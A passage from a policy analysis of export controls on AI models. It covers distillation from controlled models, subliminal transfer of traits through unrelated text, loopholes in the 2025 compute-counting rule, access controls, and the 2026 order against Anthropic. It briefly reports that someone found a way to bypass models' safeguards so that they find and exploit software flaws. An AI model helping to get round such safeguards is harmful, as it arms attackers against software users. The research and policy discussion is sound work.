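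There is no equivalent of the IAEA for model weights. P's developer could reserve the right to audit its licensees, as software companies often do, but a developer has an interest in calling a competitor's model a copy. It would be better if the developer reported its suspicions and a government agency decided. France's agreement with Pakistan is a better starting point than the German one because it let the supplier report a plant even if the buyer disagreed.

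The presumption would also need to be rebuttable. A nuclear buyer whose plant was presumed to be a copy had to admit inspectors but could otherwise run it as before, so a mistake was tolerable and the presumption could be conclusive. A company whose model was wrongly presumed to be a derivative might be unable to sell it in most of the world. The company should be able to use its training records to show whether the run began from random numbers or from P's weights, and technical tests of descent could support or undermine those records.

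Twenty years would also be far too long, because nuclear plants run for decades but a model rarely stays among the most capable for more than a year or two. A presumption that lasted two years after the licensee's last access to P would cover the time when copying P was most valuable. The promise to control actual derivatives could last longer, as it did in the nuclear agreements.

The nuclear clauses excluded public information, and that exclusion would also work well for AI models. It would exempt W, whose maker collected only pages that anyone could read. P's developer could try to designate all of P's unpublished answers as controlled technology, which might cover S. But the 1978 definition required information important to designing, building, running or maintaining a sensitive plant, and most of what a chatbot writes for its customers is not that kind of information. The developer would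 have to show that the text S's maker collected was useful for building a model, which is easier for ten trillion tokens than for one conversation.

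## Models trained on a controlled model's outputs

S's maker collected ten trillion tokens of P's output and trained S partly on them, without ever having P's weights. Whether the export control on P should also cover S depends first on how much of P's ability a model can gain by training on P's output.

### What a student learns from a teacher's text

In early 2025, researchers led by Niklas Muennighoff fine-tuned a published model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 questions, each with a worked answer from a Google reasoning model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, which would cost about $14 at $2 per chip-hour. The model solved 8 of the 30 problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition before this training and 15 afterwards. A thousand examples cannot contain much mathematics, so the model had probably learned most of it in its original training. The Google model's answers mainly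 got it to write out a long solution before giving a result.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) compares student models trained with and without a teacher model's reasoning. The experimenters fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small published model from Meta, and tested it on GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems).

| Text used to train the student | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76% | 1.01% |
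| Questions and final answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Worked solutions from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Worked solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Worked solutions from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |

The gain on school problems is very large, but the starting score was so low that part of the gain probably came from learning to format answers as the test required. On the harder problems, the best teacher added only five points to the score from training on plain questions and answers, and the worst added less than one. Student models also learned from summaries of a teacher's reasoning, which are all some companies show customers, but less than from the full reasoning.

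A student model that is already good may gain nothing from distillation. *DistillGuard* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a published model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on text from the larger Qwen3-14B. The student's score fell from 68.4 to 67.8 percent on 500 MATH problems and from 94.5 to 91.5 percent on a coding test. When it was trained on the teacher's answers without the reasoning, its mathematics score dropped to 31.4 percent. A developer that hides its model's reasoning therefore makes the model a much worse teacher. Each experiment took about 15 hours on one chip, including the time to generate the teacher's text.

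A student model's size also limits its performance. The teacher in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) is a system that solves each problem through a branching series of calls to a model. A student with 1.7 billion weights performed worse than this teacher under every training recipe, including when all of its weights were adjusted, but a student with 4 billion weights outperformed the teacher. More calls almost always improved the teacher, while the smaller student's performance showed no clear trend.

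These experiments are tiny compared with S. The closest public example is Phi-4, a model with 14 billion weights that Microsoft released in December 2024. Generated text made up about 40 percent of its original training mix, and Microsoft described OpenAI's GPT-4o as its teacher. Phi-4 scored about 80 percent on MATH, against 75 percent for GPT-4o. On a test of obscure facts it scored about 3 percent, against 39 percent for GPT-4o, presumably because a small model has less room to store them. A student can therefore reason better than its teacher while knowing far less. A model like S might be just as dangerous as P if P's danger lay in its reasoning about chemistry, but would probably be safer if the danger lay in rare facts about particular compounds.

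Producing S would cost about $133 million. Ten trillion tokens at $10 per million would cost $100 million, and the computing to train S would cost about $33 million at the rates used earlier for P. The total is roughly a quarter of the $500 million that P's computing cost, but still more than a small laboratory could pay, though almost anyone could pay for an experiment like Muennighoff's.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

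In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a teacher model can pass on a trait to a student model through unrelated text, an effect they called subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they prompted a teacher to be obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a student on the lists, which never mentioned cats. The student sometimes named the cat as its favorite animal and wrote in a playful, cat-loving style. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

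Their explanation assumes that the teacher and student begin with the same weights. The teacher's weights then change by a small amount *d*, which gives it the trait. For any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about *Jd*, where *J* is the table showing how much each output number changes when each weight changes. Training the student to copy the teacher moves the student's weights by a small positive multiple of *JᵀJd*. The dot product of this step with *d* is a positive multiple of |*Jd*|², which can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher, even if the input is a list of numbers. If the two models began with unrelated weights, *d* is not a small change and the argument fails. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that had started separately.

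Later studies disagree about the cause. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the common method of making adapters. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between models that differed in starting weights, order and source of training text, size and architecture. That study used base models, which have not yet been trained to act as chatbots, and this may explain part of the difference. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students trained on a teacher's number lists often acquired the teacher's trait or a related one, and the traits fell into clusters.

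Most of these traits are harmless preferences for an animal or a color. Cloud and colleagues also trained a small network to copy another network's outputs on random noise, and it learned to recognize more than half of a set of handwritten digits. An ability can therefore pass this way in at least a simple case. It is much less clear whether a language model could learn chemistry from lists of numbers.

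The findings matter for any rule that relies on reading a model's outputs. K is the closed model that a company built by training the published model O much further. If someone fine-tunes O on number lists that K generated, some of K's traits may pass to the new model because both started from O. An export official who read every line of the lists would find nothing to control.

### Technical Note 3

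The January 2025 rule did not depend on reading the text. Technical Note 3 to entry 4E091 instead dealt with the origin of a student's training data, in three steps:

1. Find out whether more than ten percent of the student's training operations used data that was unpublished and came from a single "data-generation model". If not, nothing is added.
2. If so, add the operations that the teacher used to generate the data.
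3. If the teacher's weights are also unpublished, add the operations that went into training the teacher.

S's training took 2×10^25 operations. Thirty percent of them used unpublished text from P, so the first condition is met. P has a trillion weights and uses about 2×10^12 operations per token, so producing ten trillion tokens took another 2×10^25. P's weights are unpublished, so its 3×10^26 training operations count too. The total is 3.4×10^26, more than three times the threshold.

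If S's maker had used P's text for 8 percent of the training, S would stay at 2×10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. The next table adds the cases in which someone has published the text or the weights.

| S's training | P's weights | Operations counted | Within 4E091? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent on unpublished text from P | Closed | 3.4×10^26 | Yes |
| 8 percent on unpublished text from P | Closed | 2×10^25 | No |
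| 30 percent on published text from P | Closed | 2×10^25 | No |
| 30 percent on unpublished text from P | Published | 4×10^25 | No |

W is not controlled, for the same reason as in the third row: its maker collected only public web pages. The last row makes sense because in that case anyone could download P itself, which is more useful than S.

The jump at ten percent is the note's biggest weakness. At exactly ten percent, S's count is 2×10^25, and one more example raises it to about 3.3×10^26. Yet at 8 percent, S would still train on about 2.7 trillion tokens of P's text, more than six times the roughly 400 billion tokens that Microsoft generated for Phi-4. If Phi-4 could beat its teacher at mathematics, S could plausibly beat P at it too.

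The maker could also keep all of P's text and dilute it by training S on more web text until the total reached 6×10^25 operations. P's text would then account for exactly ten percent, and nothing would be added. The extra computing would cost about $67 million. S would be outside the entry, and the extra training would probably make it a better model.

S's maker could also avoid the controls by posting P's answers on an open website and then claiming that they were published, because the note did not specify when the data had to be published or by whom. Ten trillion tokens take up around 40 terabytes, which is inconvenient but possible to post. A commercial company would be reluctant to give its competitors such a valuable collection, but a government-funded laboratory might not care. A drafter could close this gap by counting data as published only if it was publicly available before the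 training began and was not posted by the student's maker or its associates.

Technical Note 3 closed one loophole by treating different checkpoints (saved versions from the training run) and fine-tuned variants as a single model. A maker could not stay below 10 percent by taking 6 percent of its training data from P and 6 percent from F and counting them separately.

The note was less clear about a mixture of unrelated teachers. If several closed models generated "more than ten percent" of the training data, the note added the training operations of only the largest one. Suppose S takes 8 percent of its data from P and 8 percent from another company's closed model. Together they exceed ten percent, so one could argue that P's operations count. The better reading is that each model must exceed ten percent by itself, because the first step refers to a single model and the rule about variants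 would have little purpose if officials added all the shares together. On that reading, a student could learn entirely from closed models and stay outside the entry if it had at least ten teachers and took no more than a tenth of its training data from any of them.

The note probably did not cover text that a teacher only scores. In a common training method, a student writes several answers, a stronger teacher model scores them, and the training program favors the answers with the best scores. The scores are data from the teacher, but S's maker could argue that P generated only a few numbers and that S wrote the text.

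### A small amount of distillation on an existing model

The experiments on small students point to a larger gap. Suppose someone trains a model with 100 billion weights using 2×10^25 operations and publishes it. A company then fine-tunes it on 10,000 worked solutions from P, each 1,000 tokens long, going through the set three times, and keeps the resulting model, T, closed. The fine-tuning takes about 1.8×10^19 operations, all on P's text. This is 100 percent of the company's own training but only about one millionth of the total operations used to train T.

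The answer depends on which total the ten percent refers to. Technical Note 2 defined operations to include the original training and anything that followed, so the larger total is the natural one and T is outside the entry. The other reading would put T at more than 3×10^26 operations because of $14-scale training runs like the one in 2025. It would also affect the exemption for models derived from published ones. That exemption allowed only limited additional training, and P's operations might count toward the limit.

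The narrow result is defensible if T's abilities came mostly from its published parent, as Muennighoff's result suggests. But it means Technical Note 3 applied only to students that got a large part of their total training from one teacher. Companies more often apply distillation late, to a model that already exists, and the note covered almost none of that. A control meant to stop foreign companies from quickly catching up by copying American models' reasoning would have to cover T or restrict access to P.

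### Models A to D

S2's maker trained it on text from S, just as S's maker trained S on text from P. Whether the entry covers S2 depends on whether S's count includes P's operations when S is the teacher.

The Bureau of Industry and Security addressed a similar case in an example at the end of Technical Note 3. Model A generates data to train models B and C, which generate data to train model D. The operations that trained A are added to D's count only once. Suppose that A took 3×10^26 operations, that B, C and D each took 2×10^25 of their own, and that D took more than ten percent of its training from both B and C. The next table leaves out the operations used to generate the data.

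| Method | D's count |
|---|---|
| Add B's and C's full counts, including A in each | 6.6×10^26 |
| Add B's and C's own training, and A once | 3.6×10^26 |
| Add only the larger of B's and C's full counts, including A | 3.4×10^26 |
| Add only the larger of B's and C's own training, without A | 4×10^25 |

The last method can't be right, because the example assumes that A's operations reach D. If nobody had published B's or C's weights, the rule for several closed teachers would apply, and it leads to the third method. That rule already prevents double counting, so the example seems to have been an extra precaution. Either way, a teacher's count includes the operations inherited from its own teacher.

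S2's count is therefore about 3.6×10^26 operations, the sum of its own 2×10^25, about 2×10^24 that S used to generate the text, and S's full 3.4×10^26. If S's count had included only S's own training, S2's count would be 4.2×10^25 and the entry would not cover S2.

The note did not reduce the count with each generation. P's operations would count in full for a third student trained on S2's text, and for a fourth trained on the third's, as long as each took more than 10 percent of its training from unpublished text by the model before it. The drafters could instead have multiplied the shares, as accountants do with mixed uranium. P's share of S2 would then be 9 percent, which is below the limit, so P's operations would count only for the first student. If each share were 50 percent, they would count for the first three students, because P's share of the fourth would be 6.25 percent.

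The chain is also hard to follow in practice. S2's maker would need to know what S had learned from, how much of it was unpublished, and how many operations went into P, which developers of closed models often keep secret. The note applied whether or not the maker knew any of this. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* points out that civil penalties for export violations are a matter of strict liability, so a company can be liable without being at fault. S2's maker might therefore export a controlled model while believing that its operation count was 2×10^25. This assumes that the United States had authority over S2, which for a model trained abroad depended on the chips used to train it.

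### Definitions in other laws and licenses

Other drafters have tried to describe the same relationship for purposes other than export control, and their texts offer alternatives to using a share of operations.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 imposed safety duties on developers of very large models. It also covered any model made from one of these by *knowledge distillation*, if the new model's computing cost more than $5 million. It defined distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent abilities. S's computing cost about $33 million, so S would have qualified if its abilities were close enough to P's. T's training cost far less than $5 million, so T would not have qualified. S2 would not have been covered either, because the clause applied only to models distilled from one that met the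 main definition, and S would have been covered only as a distilled model. The governor signed the Act that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it to follow California's law more closely, so the clause is safer to use as an example of drafting than as a statement of current New York law.

The European Union's AI Act also counts computing, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, includes the computing used to generate synthetic data in that total, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on these models follow the same approach. S's own training already exceeds the EU threshold, and adding the computing used to generate P's text doubles S's total to 4×10^25. The most natural reading excludes P's training, because the recital covers work intended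 to improve the model in question, and P's developer was not trying to improve S. The EU method would therefore produce a gradual increase where Technical Note 3 produced a sudden one, but it would ignore most of what P contributed.

Two licenses for published models define derivatives by purpose rather than by a numerical threshold. CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, the 2022 license for the image generator Stable Diffusion, covers models created by transferring patterns from the original's weights or output so that the new model will perform similarly. Google's 2024 terms for its Gemma models use almost the same words and add that the outputs themselves are not derivatives. Both list synthetic data as a method of transfer and neither sets a minimum share, so T would be a derivative as clearly as S.

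The next table applies each approach to the students, supposing that P's developer had released P under one of these licenses.

| Test | S | S at 8 percent | T | S2 | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical Note 3 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| New York clause of 2025 | Covered if its abilities are similar to P's | Same | Not covered | Not covered | Probably not |
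| License terms | Covered | Covered | Covered | Probably covered, through S | Not covered |

The purpose test gives the most sensible results for S and W, since S's maker was trying to copy P and W's maker was not. It also treats the two versions of S alike. But purpose is harder to prove than a number, and a company that trained on P's text among many other sources could say it only wanted good data. A license also binds only people who accept it, and covers T, which hardly anyone would want to put under an export control. A regulator could ask both whether the maker deliberately trained a model to match a controlled one and whether the result performed nearly as well on agreed tests.

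### Whether P's answers are controlled

All of these tests apply to the student. A different approach would be to control the transfer of text from P to S's maker.

The EAR's definition of *technology*, reproduced in *Technology Definitions* by the Pentagon's export control office (DTSA), covers information in any form. The definition depends on what the information is for, not who or what wrote it. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes controls on a model's weights from controls on its dangerous outputs and on access to the running model. In his view, outputs that enable cyberattacks arguably count as technology because they can be necessary to develop or use controlled tools.

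Just Security's article goes further and argues that existing law clearly can apply to outputs. The Law Reform Institute, a research group, worked with an expert on the State Department's arms export rules to test models from four American developers. In response to straightforward questions, every model produced information that would probably be controlled in at least one category of weapons. The testers did not build anything to check whether the information was correct, so the tests show that the legal problem exists but not how useful the answers would be.

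If P's answers average 1,000 tokens, S's maker collected about ten billion of them. Even if only one in a million contained controlled information, that would be 10,000 unlicensed exports. The exporter would be P's developer, since under the article's approach the company that runs a closed model and gives the user access is responsible. But those 10,000 answers would not make the others controlled, and S's maker could still learn a great deal from uncontrolled answers, such as those about algebra.

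The collection as a whole would be unlisted even if it counted as technology for producing S. 4E001, the general entry for technology in the computer category, covers technology for making equipment and software listed in groups 4A and 4D, and 4E091 was in neither group.

The exclusion for published information does not settle the matter. Just Security argues that a reply written for one customer is not published merely because the public can use the model. The reply becomes published if the customer posts it on an open website, and in most cases posting it would not have required a license. S's maker could therefore use the escape route in Technical Note 3 without violating any control on the text.

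Another argument for controlling the text a model produces is that if customers can rebuild the model's abilities from its answers, giving them answers amounts to giving them the model. The Commerce Department might have used this argument to defend its June 2026 order against Anthropic. Mayer Brown notes that the order treated remote access as a *release*, the EAR's word for revealing controlled technology to someone. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers whether distillation could justify that treatment.

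The essay finds the argument weak. In a 2016 rule, the Bureau explained that potential access to technology is not a release unless the access actually reveals the technology. Programmers can also reconstruct something like a program's source code from its object code, the version that computers run, yet the EAR do not treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Sending object code out of the country is still an export, so this comparison helps only with users in the United States. But the essay's main point applies everywhere. P's customer never sees the weights, and the experiments suggest that a student acquires some of the teacher's abilities in its own weights, sometimes doing better than the teacher and sometimes much worse, which is closer to learning from an expert's published solutions than to receiving the expert's notes.

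If P's answers are mostly uncontrolled, a broker may sell them to a laboratory in almost any country without an export license, though this might breach P's terms of service. Regulators can then control only access to P's interface, before the text exists, or S, after training. Controlling S requires authority over a foreign company's model and evidence of what that model was trained on.

The general weapons rules still apply in the meantime. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that for more than 30 years the EAR have barred exports of any American goods, software or technology, listed or not, if the exporter knows they would support work on missiles or on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Americans may not support such work even when every item involved is foreign. An American company that sold P's answers to a laboratory it knew was training a missile-design model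 would break the law, whatever the answers contained. But S's maker would be unlikely to tell the company about the missile work, and the rule depends on what the company knows.

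## Controlling access to the parent model instead

S's maker never had P's weights, but it needed P's answers, and P's developer decides who gets those. If the developer or a government had denied S's maker access to P, nobody would have to prove afterwards that S learned from P, or claim authority over a foreign company's model. Developers already try to restrict access through their terms of service. In June 2026 the US government tried to do so through an export order.

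### The accusations and the evidence

ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* traces the public dispute to January 2025, when OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models. Anthropic made the same accusation against DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories in February 2026. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* reports that Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million exchanges and attributed them to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.AI.

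The NSA, CISA and FBI joined in on September 8, 2026, with *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accused those four companies, along with MiniMax and StepFun, of taking billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, often through intermediaries that hid who the customer was. They judged that the Chinese government probably knew, and they called distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

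The agencies' passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot list the American models and the skills involved, but no accounts or logs that an outsider could check. The agencies also date DeepSeek's use of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. DeepSeek could not have used either model to train the original R1, released in January 2025. It updated its models later, so the agencies may have misdated a correct claim.

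The agencies also alleged that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 was available to the public for about three days in June 2026 and again from July 1, and Moonshot released K3 in July. That is too little time for the main training run, though it might be enough for fine-tuning at the end. OpenAI published one of the models on Moonshot's list, GPT-oss-20b, for free download.

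The claimed scale is far below what S's maker took from P. At 1,000 tokens each, 200 million exchanges come to 200 billion tokens, which is 2 percent of S's ten trillion and about half of what Microsoft generated for Phi-4. If one company trained a model with 750 billion weights on all of those tokens once, that would take about 9×10^23 operations. This is more than ten percent of the total only if training the whole model took fewer than 9×10^24 operations. So Technical Note 3, the 2025 provision on training data from other models, would probably have added nothing to the count of a large model trained this way. If the exchanges averaged 10,000 tokens, as they might with long reasoning, the note could have added to the count.

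Moonshot denied that distillation explained K3's performance and credited changes to the model's architecture. China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes the ministry describing distillation as a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including in the US. The ministry also claimed that American companies had extensively distilled Chinese models. In at least one reported case, the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

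Kimi K2.5 is an open model, though, whereas the Chinese companies are accused of using closed models under false pretences and against the terms. The distinction is reasonable, but it rests on contract terms and honesty about identity, and export law has so far had little to do with either.

### What the US government did

The obvious tool was the Entity List, which the United States had already used against Huawei. According to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Miller & Chevalier count no additions to the list in the first half of 2026.

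In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an investigation into Chinese theft of intellectual property. After the September advisory, he wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounted to theft.

Listing DeepSeek could hinder distillation, because selling to a listed company usually requires a license even for items that are not on the control list. A large collection of P's answers would at most be such an item, so a broker who knowingly sold DeepSeek one without a license might break the law. The government would still have to show that the text counted as technology for producing a model. A listed company could also buy through a subsidiary. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule in September 2025 that extended listings to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but within two months it suspended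 the rule until November 2026.

On October 19 the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities over the alleged theft of trade secrets in Google's AI technology. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) describes this as the first use of the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act against Chinese entities. Such theft need not involve distillation. A week later China's Commerce Ministry proposed rules that would let it bar foreign companies from trade and investment if it found they had infringed Chinese trade secrets.

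The largest measure was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule that repealed 4E091 and limited remote use of advanced chips. It applies to existing arrangements, so data centers that already rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies must obtain a license by February 17, 2027, to continue. The rule also covers computing used to train or supply models for those companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

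This affects S more than T, the published model that a company fine-tuned on 10,000 of P's worked solutions. The rule's limit, 12 million units of total processing performance, allows about 7.5×10^17 operations a second at 16 bits. At a third of that speed, training S would take about two and a half years, while fine-tuning T would take a little over a minute. A Chinese company that wanted S sooner would have to use unlisted chips, chips inside China, or a data center with a license.

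### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an *is-informed letter*, which tells a particular company that it needs a license for specified exports. Under the letter, Anthropic needed a license before any export, reexport or transfer of its Fable and Mythos models, and before giving access to foreign people inside the United States, including its own employees.

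The order had little to do with distillation. Mayer Brown cites press reports that another American company had warned senior officials about a way to bypass the models' safeguards. A user who did so could have the models find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them.

Anthropic did not know its users' nationalities and said it could not block only foreign users at such short notice. It therefore switched both models off for everyone worldwide, including Americans, whom the order did not mention.

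On June 26 a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5, not Fable 5. Anthropic said the government had approved Mythos 5 for American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. On the same day, a competing developer released its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. It did this at the government's request, without any published order.

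Commerce withdrew the restriction on June 30. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* reports that both models returned on July 1 and that each company then went back to deciding which customers were a security risk.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had meanwhile sued in federal court in Washington on June 23, asking a judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, that it had built its product on the model, and that the order exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws. Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S* quotes Legion's claim that each day of the order disrupted its product and operations.

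The government ended the order a week after Legion sued. That gave Legion most of what it wanted and probably made the case moot, so a court is unlikely to decide in this case whether access to a model is an export.

According to Mayer Brown, the first letter covers Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models by name. If a company had held Fable's weights and fine-tuned them, someone would have had to decide whether the result was still Fable. That didn't matter much in June, because Anthropic kept the weights on its own servers and could switch off any version it hosted. But a student model trained on answers Fable gave between June 9 and June 12 would have been a different model, and switching Fable off could not have retrieved those answers.

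### Whether asking a model a question is an export

The Bureau has traditionally taken the view, in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, that letting someone use software on a remote server is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the reasoning for rented computing, that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user." The January 2025 rule also did not restrict remote use of controlled models.

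Under the old reasoning, if P's weights stay on a server in Virginia and a customer in Singapore receives text, nothing on the control list crosses the border unless that text contains controlled technology. The June letter instead treated access to the model as a release of the model.

Mayer Brown points out several difficulties with that. The EAR define technology by the item it is for, and the letter did not specify any item for which Fable was required. Commerce could probably have found one, because the control list includes some hacking tools, but it would then have been controlling the model because of certain dangerous answers, which a customer asking for a recipe does not receive. The military-intelligence provision behind the letter is also tied to particular countries, such as China and Russia, so it is hard to use it to require a license for every foreign person in the world,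 including Legion's staff in Canada.

Its other basis was the Commerce Department's power to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. That power fits an advanced AI model much better, but it leaves open whether a customer who only sends the model questions has received the technology.

Congress has been considering a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Bureau regulate remote access to controlled items in addition to exports, reexports and transfers. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), and senators from both parties sponsored a companion bill. WilmerHale still described it as a proposal in mid-November. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce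 it.

The bill's sponsors were mainly thinking of Chinese companies that rent advanced chips abroad. The bill might cover models too, since P's weights are a US-origin item, although a customer could argue that asking P questions is not access to its weights. The bill also counts against the June letter, because Congress would not need to grant this power if Commerce already had it, and the Bureau itself had lobbied for the bill.

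In its November rule, the Bureau avoided the problem for chips without waiting for Congress by attaching the condition to the hardware. Sending a chip to a data center, or changing what the data center does with it, requires a license if the center will serve Chinese companies above the limit. The allowance for small amounts of American content does not apply, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

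The Bureau also maintains that an October 2023 rule already banned such rentals. Many companies had assumed it did not, and The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) harshly criticizes a prohibition that nobody was told about for three years.

The same method could work for a model whose weights are abroad. If P's developer put a copy on a server in Brazil, the Bureau could, without any new law, license that export on condition that the server does not answer requests from certain companies. But the method does not cover P's servers in the United States, because there is no export to which the Bureau could attach a condition. This is the main gap that Congress would have to fill.

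### Access controls against S, T and S2

Access control works best against large collections because they are hard to hide. Anthropic's February figures average about 670 exchanges per account. The next table applies that rate to the two hypothetical students and to Anthropic's September total, assuming 1,000 tokens per exchange.

| Collection | Exchanges | Accounts needed at the February rate |
|---|---|---|
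| T's training text | 10,000 | 15 |
| Anthropic's September total | 200 million | 300,000 |
| S's training text | 10 billion | 15 million |

S's maker could use each account much more heavily, but the September advisory lists heavy use among the signs developers should look for, along with accounts that never pause and groups of accounts that behave alike. A developer would have a good chance of noticing anyone who collected ten trillion tokens through ordinary-looking accounts, while T's maker could collect the tokens it needs from one office without much risk of being noticed.

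There is some evidence that the developers' own measures have had an effect. Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, and one person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. This is a single anonymous source, and a company that is late has reason to blame somebody else. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects these safeguards to have an effect sooner than the chip rules, because they affect the later stages of training, which developers use to update existing models. He expects the chip rules to matter more for new flagship models.

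Refusing accounts is also harder when the customer is a legitimate company. The Atlantic Council cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parents as having likely ties to the Chinese military, but no export rule stopped the sales. Google allows such use in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that ban distillation, while OpenAI serves some Chinese-owned companies outside China and Hong Kong. OpenAI later suspended API users affiliated with Alibaba over suspected distillation. Each developer weighs revenue against risk for each customer, and because they decide differently, a laboratory refused by one can try another.

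The September advisory also suggested giving suspected distillers worse output. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that developers could limit the depth of a model's reasoning, vary its style, or quietly switch the customer to a weaker model. This is a clever response to false identities, because a company that doesn't know it has been caught has no reason to open a new account. But it harms honest customers whom the developer suspects by mistake. If a developer had ten million honest accounts and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, 10,000 customers would pay for a model they weren't getting. I would limit silent changes to cases that a person has reviewed, and ask other suspected customers to prove who they are.

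These measures don't help once answers have left the server. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign companies have bought records of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts. The original customers didn't need false names, and P's developer would have seen nothing unusual. The developer could forbid resale in its terms, but a buyer abroad has not agreed to them.

S2's maker trained it on text from S and never needed an account with P's developer, so controlling access to P can prevent S2 only by preventing S. Once S exists, its maker decides who may query it. If that maker publishes the weights, as Chinese developers often do, anyone can query S, and in that case Technical Note 3 would not have covered S2 either.

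Access control does nothing against Q and F, because their makers have P's weights and can run P themselves, with no account, no usage limit and no hidden reasoning. If someone stole P's weights and posted them, anyone with enough chips could generate as much of P's text as they wanted, even if its developer closed every account.

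## Proving that one model came from another

When access controls fail, an official who wants to apply the export control to a model has to show that it came from P, which its maker may not admit. On Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, makers can leave the field for a model's parent blank, and nobody checks what they enter. Over 60 percent of models there document no parent, according to *modelDNA* (2026).

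An examiner who has the weights of both models can prove much more than one who can only query the suspect model. Some tests work only if the original model's developer prepared for them before anyone copied the model.

### Comparing the weights

The simplest check is a hash, a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing a single weight changes the code, so a hash can identify exact copies of the original model but not quantized or fine-tuned versions of it.

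A better method treats each model as one long list of numbers and computes the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The cosine is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. If rounding P to 4 bits causes an error of 1.2 percent, as estimated earlier, the cosine between P and Q is about 0.994. For two lists of a trillion random numbers, it would typically be within about a millionth of 0. Separately trained models have some structure in common, so their cosine would be further from 0, but nobody could mistake 0.994 for a coincidence.

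Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this kind of comparison into a test with a known error rate. Each layer of a model contains thousands of units, each with its own row of weights. The random numbers at the start of training determine the order of these rows, and fine-tuning changes the weights but not the order. The test pairs each row in one model with the most similar row in the other. If one model descends from the other, row 1 mostly pairs with row 1, and row 2 with row 2. If the models started separately, the pairing is random. The test produces a *p-value*, the probability that two unrelated models would match at least this well.

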